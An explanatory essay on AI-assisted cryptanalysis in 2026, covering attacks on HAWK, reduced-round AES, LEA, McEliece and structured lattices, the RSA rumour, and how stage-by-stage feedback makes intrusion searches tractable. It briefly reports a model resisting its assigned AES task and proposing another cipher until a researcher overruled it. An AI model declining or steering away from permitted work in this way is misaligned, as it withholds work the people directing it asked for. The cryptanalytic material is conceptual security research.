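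The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. Apart from rotation and scale, this lattice is a rectangular grid with spacing 1 in just over half of its directions and √2 in the rest. Straznickas and Weis adapt a method by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers. It can find the short vectors of such a grid by solving the shortest-vector problem in only n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in the version's name. For HAWK-512, that is 257 dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles's method then turns V into a working private key.

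Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing at its own prices. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

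### What "half the key strength" means

Anthropic's announcement says that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, and that it reduces the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version the designers published as a challenge, from 2^64 to 2^38. These are different claims, because halving the exponent would give 2^32.

"Half" refers to the exponent, which is proportional to the number of dimensions in the shortest-vector problem. For very long keys, the old attack needs about n dimensions and the new one about n/2. For short keys, the old attack needs noticeably fewer than n, so the new one saves less.

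| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, old attack | 211 | 452 | 940 |
| Dimensions, new attack | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| New as a share of old | 61% | 57% | 55% |
| Cost of solving one shortest-vector problem | 2^62 → 2^38 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^274 → 2^150 |
| Cost of the whole attack, proven bound for the new one | not given | 2^150 → 2^108 | 2^288 → 2^182 |
| Cost of the new attack, heuristic estimate | not given | 2^81 | 2^146.5 |

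Straznickas and Weis calculate the old cost for HAWK-256 as 2^62, slightly below the announcement's 2^64. The fifth row counts logic gates and includes every repetition the proof allows for, so its exponents fall by much less than half. In their heuristic estimate, which uses the same kind of reasoning as HAWK's designers, the exponents fall by close to half.

Going from 2^64 to 2^38 reduces the attack's work by a factor of 67 million. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each within a few hours on a server with 96 processor cores. That is much longer than 2^38 simple instructions would take, because the formula leaves out a lot of overhead.

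The attack is still exponential, though. Its proven running time rises from 2^108 for HAWK-512 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, and both are far too long to be practical. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small size and speed were the main reasons to choose HAWK. They had known of the attack since June and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company newsletter, says that the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the public announcement, and that an outside cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five hours. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising.

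Human researchers were working on similar ideas. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the Cryptology ePrint Archive received *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which proves a weaker reduction by a different method. For HAWK-512, the best previous proof required solving the shortest-vector problem in 513 dimensions. The paper's proof requires 385, compared with 257 for the attack Mythos Preview found.

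### A claimed attack that failed

A month earlier, Nelson, Limbrey and two colleagues (2026) had described a potentially far more damaging attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. Their algorithm would recover HAWK's private key in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions about numbers held. Longer keys would then be little help. They said they had not tested the assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

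Saarinen tested them with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. He worked in small steps, with checks at each one. The algorithm makes random attempts until one succeeds, so it is fast only if the expected number of attempts grows slowly with the key size. With n = 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, and with n = 16, none of 51 did.

The second result proves little by itself, because even at the first success rate, 51 attempts would produce only about a third of a success on average. The class number, a quantity from number theory that should roughly match the number of attempts needed, provided better evidence. Its average rose from 242 to 87,330 when n doubled. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and estimates that the class number grows even faster than exponentially. He had written up his objection by 5 July, ten days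 after the claim appeared. One of the four researchers, Cong Ling of Imperial College London, later acknowledged that the assumption was wrong.

The models sped up testing here. Implementing the algorithm took two days, when a specialist would have needed weeks. The experiment showed that the algorithm still needs the exponential search that the paper claimed to have removed.

### Seven rounds of AES

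Anthropic's other main result is Mythos Preview's improved attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. The method is related to the meet-in-the-middle attack on double DES.

Four rounds of AES can be tested on 256 messages that are identical except for one byte, which takes all 256 possible values. Recording the byte at one position in each result gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of this length, but the four rounds can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list. An attacker can therefore compute a table of these lists in advance without knowing the key. He then guesses the few key bytes that affect the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and checks whether the resulting list is in the table. If it is, his guess is almost certainly right. This gives him partial feedback, since he can confirm some bytes of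 the key before he knows the others.

A table of 2^200 entries would be useless against a 128-bit key, but later researchers found ways to shrink it. Derbez, Fouque and Jean published the strongest version of the attack in 2013, in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. It still had to try all 256 values of one byte of the key for every candidate it examined.

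Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, explain how Mythos Preview removed that guess. The unknown byte acts through the S-box, the step that replaces each byte with another. The S-box has a short formula, based on reciprocals in a special arithmetic with only 256 numbers, which Courtois and Pieprzyk had hoped to use against the whole cipher. Because of this formula, each value v from the table corresponds to a value g = s²v + s on the attacker's side, where s is unknown but the same for the whole list.

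The attacker therefore needs to identify the list by a property that doesn't depend on s. For an example in ordinary arithmetic, suppose the table values are 1, 3, 4 and 10. If s is 2, the attacker sees 6, 14, 18 and 42. If s is 3, he sees 12, 30, 39 and 93. In all three lists, the gap between the first two numbers is a third of the gap between the last two. He can compare such ratios with those in the table without knowing s.

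The real fingerprint is more complicated because the attacker doesn't know the order of the values. It uses sums over all pairs, and at first computing these sums took long enough to cancel out the saving. The model then found several ways to speed up the computation. The finished attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 version, depending on how the operations are counted.

Sources disagree about which earlier attack was the best, because attackers can trade time, data and memory against one another.

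| Attack on seven-round AES-128 | Chosen plaintexts | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best according to Nasr and Carlini | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| Earlier best according to Fluri and colleagues | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
| Mythos Preview's attack | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^90 |

The time column leaves out the work the victim's system does to encrypt the chosen plaintexts. Some published comparisons include that work and list the 2013 attack in the first row at 2^105. Counted that way, the new attack also takes about 2^105 operations, so it is no real improvement. The attack in the second row would need about a fiftieth as much work in total, but far more memory. Mythos Preview made the attacker's own computation much faster, but that computation was not the main obstacle.

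In early runs the model was reluctant to try, concluding that AES was too well studied to leave anything easy to find. Sceptics make much the same argument from decades of failed attacks. A researcher told the model to look for new ideas and, when it later proposed switching to another cipher, refused. Anthropic says the central idea came three days after that refusal, and that the model produced about a billion tokens (short pieces of text) before the attack reached its final form.

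Specialists had reached a similar idea. The day after Anthropic's announcement, the ePrint archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the reciprocals in the S-box to reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack. Bao, Guo and colleagues remark that nobody had examined this use of a well-known property before. Their paper makes it more plausible that the AI's attack works, and it also suggests that people who knew the field could find the idea themselves.

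### LEA and Serpent

A third result received less attention but brought a bigger practical change. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, with 24 rounds in its 128-bit version. According to Anthropic, the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 plaintext pairs and 2^86 operations. Mythos Preview developed a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where earlier attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs.

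These attacks do not break the full ciphers. But an improvement from 2^86 operations to an hour on a desktop shows that an exponent may mean little when it only records the best attack people have found so far. Anyone with the program could check the LEA attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Anthropic had not released the details in July, and said it still had to work out why some keys are harder to recover and whether the method extends to 14 rounds.

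### A week to find, a month to check

The AES attack is much harder to check because nobody can run it. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed several hundred hours of work over nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Nasr and Carlini tested the parts of the attack separately. They proved that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint, and used a machine-checked proof and computer experiments to support the claim that wrong keys rarely do. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, a technical walkthrough of the result, reports that their program recovered 50 out of 50 keys on full-size seven-round AES, but only after they had given it the one table entry that should match and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would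 have to find. These tests are good evidence that the parts work, but weaker evidence for the exact speed-up, which depends on estimated operation counts because the full attack is too large to run.

Green thinks the main bottleneck is checking results. In his experience, models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. An attack like the one on HAWK is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. For other results, a machine-checked proof helps only if someone has made sure that the theorem is stated correctly. He considers the AES result a small step and the HAWK result much more significant. The HAWK attack concerns him because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and AI is good at applying known tools thoroughly.

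Saarinen agrees that most of the ingredients were familiar to HAWK's designers. He is sceptical of the impression AI companies give that research can be done with single prompts, because he has to direct the models step by step in his own work. He also uses models from different companies to check one another. He says checking was already a problem before AI. Some conference papers now run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read. He expects conferences to start demanding proofs that a computer can verify.

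Cong Ling went much further, writing to NIST's post-quantum forum on 30 July that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that, in the worst case, AI might break every human-designed cryptosystem. He had reason to feel overtaken, since his group had published its own method for reducing the dimension of a related lattice problem that spring, and AI-assisted testing had then exposed the mistake in its guessing attack. The July results support him on speed, because two non-specialist teams using a model got ahead of people who had studied these problems for years. But his worst case needs much stronger evidence. The new HAWK attack remains exponential, the AES attack stops three rounds short of the full cipher and needs an impossible amount of data, and human specialists submitted related results within two days of Anthropic's announcement.

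## Can AI undermine public-key encryption itself? The McEliece and lattice results

HAWK was still a candidate when its designers withdrew it, so hardly anyone depended on it. In the second half of 2026, researchers also published attacks on two established families of public-key encryption. One is McEliece, which dates from 1978 and hides messages behind deliberate errors. The other is lattice cryptography, which already protects much of the web. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, the lattice standard for agreeing on keys. If both families were broken, few candidates would remain for post-quantum public-key encryption, and we would be closer to the world Impagliazzo called Minicrypt.

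### Decoding a disguised code

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to data so the recipient can repair mistakes. The simplest one repeats every bit three times, and a recipient who gets 110 assumes the sender meant 111. Better codes correct more errors with less repetition, but only someone who knows how the code works can correct those errors quickly.

Robert McEliece turned this into an encryption method. The key's owner picks a code from a large family called Goppa codes, scrambles its description and publishes the result as a table of bits. A sender uses the table to turn a message into a longer string, then deliberately flips some of the bits. The owner can undo the scrambling and correct the errors. To an attacker, the code looks random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code.

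The smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme, encodes 2,720 bits as 3,488, and the sender then flips 64 of them. There are about 2^456 ways to choose the 64, but an attacker doesn't have to try them all. He can pick 2,720 positions at random and hope that the sender flipped none of them. If so, he can recover the message with linear algebra. This works about once in 2^143 attempts. Refined versions of the method take about 2^150 bit operations in all, according to the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation* (2026).

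### The August distinguisher

That method treats the public key as a random table and ignores its secret structure. Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, showed in August that this structure can be detected. Their algorithm runs on an ordinary computer and distinguishes a McEliece public key from a random table in n^O(log n) steps, where n is the length of the code. They prove that its success rate approaches 100% as the codes get longer, and it applies to every size that NIST considered.

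Earlier distinguishers were far slower. The best one published by June would have needed between 2^454 and 2^610 operations on the smallest version, depending on the linear algebra. The Classic McEliece Team pointed out that an attacker could do better by trying all 2^256 seeds from which the software generates its private keys. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), a podcast episode recorded on 13 August, Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, recalled that the new one needs somewhere around 2^115 operations. That is still too many to be practical, but it is a huge drop in two months.

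AI seems to have contributed nothing to this result. Ghoshal and colleagues were trying to build a system for private information retrieval, which lets people look up a database entry without revealing which one they want. The attempt failed, and they noticed that the reason it failed also exposed McEliece keys. Deirdre Connolly, one of the podcast's hosts, said the paper did not appear to involve AI.

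Ghoshal and colleagues then extended the distinguisher to read messages. As Peikert explains it, the attacker attaches the encrypted message to the public key, makes an adjustment for one bit position and runs the distinguisher. The result looks random if the sender flipped that bit, and still looks like a McEliece key if not. By repeating this for each position, the attacker can find all the flipped bits with 3,488 tests instead of searching 2^456 patterns, although each test still takes an impractical amount of work. This part of the attack is heuristic, meaning it relies on assumptions that experiments support but nobody has proved.

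In the August version of their paper, Ghoshal and colleagues claimed to recognise public keys and to decrypt messages. Peikert says they left recovery of the private key for later work. Without that key, an attacker has to start again with each message. The AI Frontiers essay is therefore wrong to describe the August result as reducing the work needed to find the key.

The difference is still smaller than it would be for most distinguishers. In June the Classic McEliece Team had dismissed attempts to recognise keys, because the scheme's security depends instead on nobody being able to recover a random message from its encrypted form. That was a fair answer to the June preprint, but the August attack does recover messages. Peikert also had older doubts. Attackers have broken virtually all of the many proposed McEliece variants with smaller keys or other codes, and he had never heard a good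 explanation of why the original should be safe when the variants were not.

### HOVER and the key labelled 2^252

AI did contribute to an attack two weeks later. In *HOVER*, Saarinen (2026) recovered private keys for five McEliece challenges from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. He started from a method that Hemmert and Wiemers had presented at that summer's CRYPTO conference. That method looks for polynomial relations that only a Goppa code satisfies, then searches for a few special directions among them. Saarinen replaced the search with a much faster linear algebra step, which he says a language model found.

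One of the five challenges was TII-252, named after an estimate that finding its key by brute force would take 2^252 steps. That estimate was a poor guide to the challenge's difficulty from the start, so it would be misleading to count this as one of the largest gaps ever between a key space and the work of a real attack. Encryption in TII-252 flips only 11 of 1,008 bits, and the ordinary guessing method described above should decrypt a message of that size after about 2^36 attempts. When TII published the challenges in 2023, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein objected that flipping so few bits made the secret structure unusually easy to attack. He predicted that people would mistake a break of these challenges for a break of McEliece.

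Saarinen writes that HOVER, in its present form, does not appear to threaten the sizes that Classic McEliece uses. His result is better evidence of how AI helps cryptanalysts. The model found a way to calculate something that others had searched for, which is how most of the shortcuts in the history of factoring came about.

### Can anyone recover a full-size McEliece key?

Within two weeks of the distinguisher's appearance, Vedenev proposed using its relations to recover the key. His method collects equations about the secret at a series of positions in the code until there are enough to solve for it. The equations have to be independent. For example, 2x + 2y = 10 adds nothing to x + y = 5. Vedenev assumed that every new position would supply a full batch of independent equations.

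Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, reports experiments that contradict this. Early positions do supply large batches of equations, but just before the attacker has enough, each further position adds only one. Apon gives an algebraic reason for this and concludes that the attack needs more than 259 positions for the largest version of Classic McEliece. The number of positions appears in the exponent of the running time, so the attack would take more than 2^1500 bit operations, far more than guessing the 256-bit seed would.

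*Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece* (Saarinen, 2026, last revised in September) gives a far lower estimate for a related attack. It estimates that recovering a key takes 2^127 bit operations for the smallest version and 2^137 for the largest.

| Attack on the smallest version | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Trying every pattern of 64 errors | 2^456 |
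| Trying every seed for the private key | 2^256 |
| Reading one message, treating the code as random | 2^150 |
| Recovering the key, by Saarinen's conditional estimate | 2^127 |

Both estimates can be right, because Apon's lower limit applies to Vedenev's algorithm and Saarinen analyses a different one. But Saarinen's figures assume, as he states, that the attacker's tests will correctly identify enough of the hidden values. They also leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, and the attack on the smallest version needs about 350 terabytes of memory.

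If the assumption holds, cryptographers would call this a break, since NIST expects the smallest version to resist about 2^143 operations. Longer keys would not help much, because going from the smallest version to the largest raises Saarinen's estimate by a factor of only about 1,700. Even so, the attack would be too slow to read McEliece messages, since a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need 4.6 trillion years for the smallest key. Saarinen also refers to an analysis of the same kind of attack by Ghoshal and colleagues, so AI Frontiers' description fits this later work better than the August paper, provided that readers treat the cost as an estimate.

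A fair test would run the attack on small codes with a realistic share of errors. The Classic McEliece Team lists a series of such challenges, and people have solved the smallest 28. A key-recovery method that really is faster should be able to solve the next one.

### Finding the nearest point in a lattice

ML-KEM and its companion for signatures, ML-DSA, depend on learning with errors, the problem that the SALSA project tried to teach a neural network to solve. Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 16. Anyone who can solve simultaneous equations could find the secret from the exact equations 2x + 7y = 7 and 5x + 3y = 13. But if an error of 1 is added to each answer, making them 8 and 14, solving the equations as if they were exact gives the wrong values, x = 9 and y = 1.

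The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns instead of two. The error-free lists of answers form a lattice in hundreds of dimensions, and the published answers are a point slightly off that lattice. An attacker who could find the closest lattice point could remove the errors and solve for the secret. Cryptographers call finding that point the closest-vector problem. It is related to the shortest-vector problem, which the attack on HAWK relies on.

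Equations with every coefficient chosen at random would take up a great deal of space, so ML-KEM builds them from square blocks with 256 rows. Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. In a block with four columns, the row 4, 1, 6, 2 would be followed by −2, 4, 1, 6. So 256 numbers describe a block that would otherwise need 65,536. Lattices with this kind of pattern are called structured. The number of rows in a block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks side by side is the rank, k. ML-KEM's three security levels have ranks of 2, 3 and 4, all with n = 256.

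For years, the pattern in structured lattices did not seem to weaken their security. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the pattern and treat a structured lattice like any other.

### Two surprises in August

AI produced evidence that lattice problems are hard before it produced evidence against them. On 1 August OpenAI published a proof about approximate versions of the closest-vector problem, which accept any grid point whose distance is within a given factor of the smallest possible. A larger factor makes the problem easier. The proof, produced by OpenAI's model, shows that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even when the factor is n^(1/400), where n is now the number of dimensions. The previous record, from the late 1990s, was for a factor that grows more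 slowly than any positive power of n. Within days other people had used AI models to raise the exponent to almost 1/2.

Peikert told Security Cryptography Whatever that he had not expected the result to be true, and that its approach was unlike anything he knew. He did not think the result made encryption provably safe, and described the added confidence as "kind of a vibes thing". Lattice schemes rely on factors of about n or more, and there are strong reasons to think the problem stops being NP-hard for factors beyond the square root of n.

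The other surprise was a preprint that claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is named after the symmetries of a regular polygon. These symmetries include rotations and flips. Shor's algorithm works because a quantum computer is good at finding a hidden shift among rotations, which is how it finds the period of a sequence. No one knows how to make this method work efficiently when flips are included, as they are in the dihedral coset problem. Lattice problems can be converted into this problem with modest overhead, so the claimed algorithm would have broken nearly all lattice cryptography.

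By 13 August readers had found substantial errors in more than one part of the proof. Peikert warned that a flawed proof does not show that the approach is hopeless, and expected a clearer verdict soon. The podcast's notes, published later that month, link to a refutation. In April 2024, Chen had announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some forms of learning with errors in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024), but that proof also contained a mistake. *Beyond LWE* (2026), from October, considers what cryptographers could still rely on if someone solved the dihedral coset problem. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), from November, presents a slower algorithm for a variant of that problem.

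### The four papers of 30 November

Three months after that refutation, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, reporting results found by an unreleased Claude model. On 16 November, Anthropic had shown the results to several of the 21 cryptographers who later formed a review panel. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of learning with errors. For a fixed rank, the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, the same quasi-polynomial growth as the distinguisher for McEliece. Cryptographers had believed that the number of steps would grow exponentially with n.

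The algorithm exploits the repeating pattern in the blocks, so it doesn't work on unstructured lattices. It also needs a quantum computer. Anthropic also looked for faster attacks on the mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and for faster quantum attacks on the unstructured ones, but reported finding none.

At the sizes in use, the new method is far slower than the old ones. The review group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimated its cost on the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even with assumptions that favour the attacker, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Guessing the 256-bit key that ML-KEM delivers would take far fewer operations.

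Some news reports made the attack look much more feasible because an exponent lost its superscript formatting. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says that the attacker would need a quantum computer with "at least 21000" quantum bits. That is smaller than the machine Webster, Berent and colleagues think could factor RSA-2048. NPR adds that the computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, which makes sense only if the number is 2^1000. The review group's figure also counts operations, not quantum bits. Martin reports it correctly.

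To illustrate where the new method might become faster than the old one, suppose that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(16 log2 n), which equals 2^(16 (log2 n)^2). With the constant 16, the new attack takes just above 2^1000 steps at n = 256, an assumption that favors the attacker.

| Degree n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
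| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |

The new attack overtakes the old one somewhere between the last two rows, where both are hopeless. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also stay at n = 256 at every security level, because they reach the higher levels by adding blocks, which raises the rank instead. The rank appears in the exponent of the new algorithm's running time, so extra blocks make this attack harder too. FN-DSA, the standard that NIST is developing from Falcon, reaches its higher level by doubling n, but only from 512 to 1,024. Ryan adds that the size of the errors and the number at which the arithmetic wraps around strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

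### Support for plainer lattices

The review group judges that Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers refine estimates of how well existing techniques work and show how a solution to one lattice problem helps to solve another.

Links between problems matter because they can connect the worst case to the average case, which most hardness theorems don't do. For lattices, mathematicians have proved that anyone who could break random keys of certain kinds could also solve the hardest cases of a related problem. But these theorems guarantee much less difficulty than the size of the key suggests. In Peikert's example, the theorem guarantees only that breaking a key in 10n dimensions is at least as hard as solving a problem in n dimensions. Better theorems can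 therefore raise confidence in a scheme without making it harder to attack.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the quantum algorithm is "a limited signal" of possible future weaknesses in structured lattices. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

Structured lattices had also become somewhat weaker against ordinary computers by then. The review group mentions recent attacks that take slightly less than exponential time and use another OpenAI result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely used conjecture held that the logical-formula problem, one of Adams's examples of hardness, takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem may still be far too hard to solve at large sizes, but OpenAI has disproved a standard assumption about the kind of hardness Adams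 wanted people to rely on.

### How far to trust the quantum algorithm

Nobody can confirm the quantum algorithm by running it, although people could do so with the attack on HAWK. Ryan told The Wall Street Journal in *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, "You can't just use a machine and check it." Whether the algorithm works depends on the proof, and proofs of this kind had failed in 2024 and again in August.

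Anthropic published versions of its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. This should rule out the kind of gap that invalidated the dihedral coset claim, but the formal statements still have to match the theorems in the papers. Martin reports that only AI models had made that comparison, and that no human mathematicians had independently checked the proofs. The review group calls its own judgement an initial assessment. The result is therefore better supported than the two failed claims, but less certain than an attack that people can run.

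### The rumour about RSA-2048

Many people first heard about this research as a rumour that RSA had been broken. Word spread after Anthropic's findings came up at an invitation-only workshop at MIT in mid-November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the last few days. On Friday 27 November, Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and that it would not endanger any system in use. On Sunday, Stephen Weis, the Anthropic engineer who had factored RSA-896 in September, posted a link to the review group's new website and then had to explain that the post was not an announcement.

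The rumour was false. The algorithm exploits a pattern in structured lattices, which RSA does not use, and none of the four papers contains a faster way to factor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a real but much more modest advance against RSA, from a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimisation made the known quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. That attack still needs a quantum computer that no one has built.

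The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an advance copy, tried to calm people by saying that the result did not concern RSA. The Block reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him. His criticism is fair, because although two weeks of private review gave the cryptographers time to work out how much computation the attack would need, Anthropic could have said publicly in one sentence that RSA was unaffected without revealing the attack.

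### How close is a practical break?

The review group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the quantum attack in the near future, but they would have to be enormous to make it competitive. The smallest version of ML-KEM should be about as hard to break as AES-128, so the attack would have to take somewhere near 2^128 operations. Getting there from 2^1000 means halving the exponent three times, and each halving would be about as large as Claude's improvement on HAWK. Even then, the attack would only match existing ones, which are themselves impractical, and it would still require a quantum computer.

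First versions of a proof often leave a lot of room for improvement. When Peikert asked an AI model to improve OpenAI's exponent of 1/400, the model reached 1/28 just by tidying up the calculations. But the review group's estimate already includes some optimisation by AI, so the easiest improvements may be gone. This approach looks very unlikely to break ML-KEM in the next few years.

Peikert puts less weight on such figures. In August, he said of the dihedral coset claim that a new approach to lattices either works or it doesn't, and that if it works, cryptographers should abandon the affected schemes without arguing over exact factors. The Classic McEliece Team takes nearly the opposite view, choosing key sizes by how much computation actual attacks require and treating claims about growth rates as irrelevant to its users. The team's approach is the sensible one for choosing a key size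 today, because an attack that needs 2^1000 operations threatens nobody. Peikert's is the better guide for data that has to stay secret for 30 years, because SIKE went from unbroken to useless in a single step that no estimate of the computation needed for earlier attacks would have predicted.

Measured the same way, by the actual work an attack takes, McEliece is under more threat than ML-KEM, although it got far fewer headlines. The August distinguisher runs on an ordinary computer and lowers the estimates for the real sizes, and people seem to have found it without AI. Saarinen's figure of 2^127 is much closer to feasible than 2^1000, but it is still far out of reach and may depend on a false assumption.

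Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the lattice attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. He also thinks people should encourage AI companies to attack cryptography, because only surviving such attempts makes a scheme trustworthy. This is a good argument if outsiders know how hard the companies tried. A model's failure to break a cipher in two hours is much weaker evidence of security than a failure after months of work. The review group has therefore asked AI laboratories to publish their failures as well, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

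## Does breaking into systems require a combinatorial search?

People who argue from combinatorial explosion can reply that finding a way around the encryption is also a search. A large program can run in more ways than a cipher has keys, and an intrusion into a company's network is a chain of choices, each with many options. If the attacker has to try the combinations one by one, going around the encryption should be as hopeless as guessing the key.

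### Counting the paths through a program

A branch is a point where a program does one thing or another depending on its input. One branch gives a program two possible paths, and each further independent branch doubles the number. This growth is called path explosion. Real programs have thousands of branches, but 40 independent ones are enough to give about a trillion paths, and 128 give as many paths as AES-128 has keys.

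Path explosion is an obstacle for some tools. In symbolic execution, a tool treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out what conditions the input must meet for the program to follow a given path. A solver then looks for an input that meets them. In *Fuzzing*, a review of open problems in software testing, Böhme and Cadar (2020) describe this as a systematic way of listing a program's "interesting" paths. No tool could list all of them in a large program.

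But the number of paths is a poor guide to how hard a bug is to find. Suppose a program with 128 branches crashes whenever three of them go a particular way, whatever the other 125 do. One path in eight then leads to the crash, so picking paths at random would find it in about eight tries. By contrast, only one value in 2^128 is right for a 128-bit key. Path explosion is a bigger problem for proving that the program never crashes, because the proof has to cover every path.

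Some bugs can be reached only if many branches all go the right way. With 50 such branches, a random path reaches the bug about once in 10^15 tries. An attacker's chance of finding such a bug depends mainly on whether they can tell when they have some of the branches right.

### When an attacker can test one stage at a time

Suppose an intrusion has eight stages, and at each stage the attacker has 100 options, only one of which works. There are 100^8, or 10^16, possible chains. If he learns only whether the whole chain worked, he may have to try them all. If he can see whether each stage worked, he can solve them one at a time, which takes at most 100 tries per stage, or 800 altogether.

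Feedback that comes less often still helps a great deal.

| The attacker learns whether he is right | Most tries he could need |
|---|---|
| after every stage | 800 |
| after every second stage | 40,000 |
| after every fourth stage | 200 million |
| only at the end | 10^16 |

The difficulty depends mostly on the longest stretch without feedback. Adding a ninth stage multiplies the number of tries by 100 in the bottom row but adds only 100 tries in the top row.

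If the attacker has 10,000 AI agents that each try one option per round, they need up to 10^12 rounds without feedback, which takes 32,000 years at one round per second. With feedback after every stage, they need eight rounds. Only 100 of the agents are useful in each round, because none can start the next stage until one succeeds at the current one.

In a real intrusion, an option can work and still lead to a dead end, so the attacker has to go back. Several options may also work at the same stage, which makes the search easier. If ten of the 100 options worked, the attacker would need only about ten tries per stage. But if a stage requires a randomly chosen 128-bit key, the attacker won't get past it by trial and error and needs a chain that avoids it.

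### The password flaw in TENEX

TENEX, an operating system from the 1970s, accidentally gave users this kind of feedback. According to Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, TENEX compared a guessed password with the real one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. Every wrong guess produced the same message, after a three-second delay meant to slow guessing. But a user could place the guess at the edge of a block of memory, so that reading past the edge caused a different error, which showed that the last character before the edge was right.

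Each character in a TENEX password had 128 possible values, so an eight-character password had 2^56 possibilities, as many as a DES key. Trying half of them at three seconds per guess would take 3.4 billion years. With the flaw, a user needed an average of 64 tries per character, or 512 for the whole password, which would take about 26 minutes. The three-second delay still worked as designed, but it was too short to protect a password that could be found in so few guesses.

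Lampson says the designers missed this "obscure and amusing bug" because the interface between programs and the operating system was so complex. The features that caused it looked harmless, and most of them had nothing to do with passwords. Modern software has far more features to combine. It also gives a lot of feedback on purpose, since honest users need to know what went wrong.

A cipher doesn't have to be useful to someone with the wrong key, so its designers can try to make every wrong key look equally wrong. In AES, changing any one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output. If AES confirmed each of the key's 16 bytes separately, an attacker would need at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries. Attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds recover a little feedback about the key, but as far as anyone knows, the full ten rounds leave none that an attacker could use.

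### Why each new bug costs more than the last

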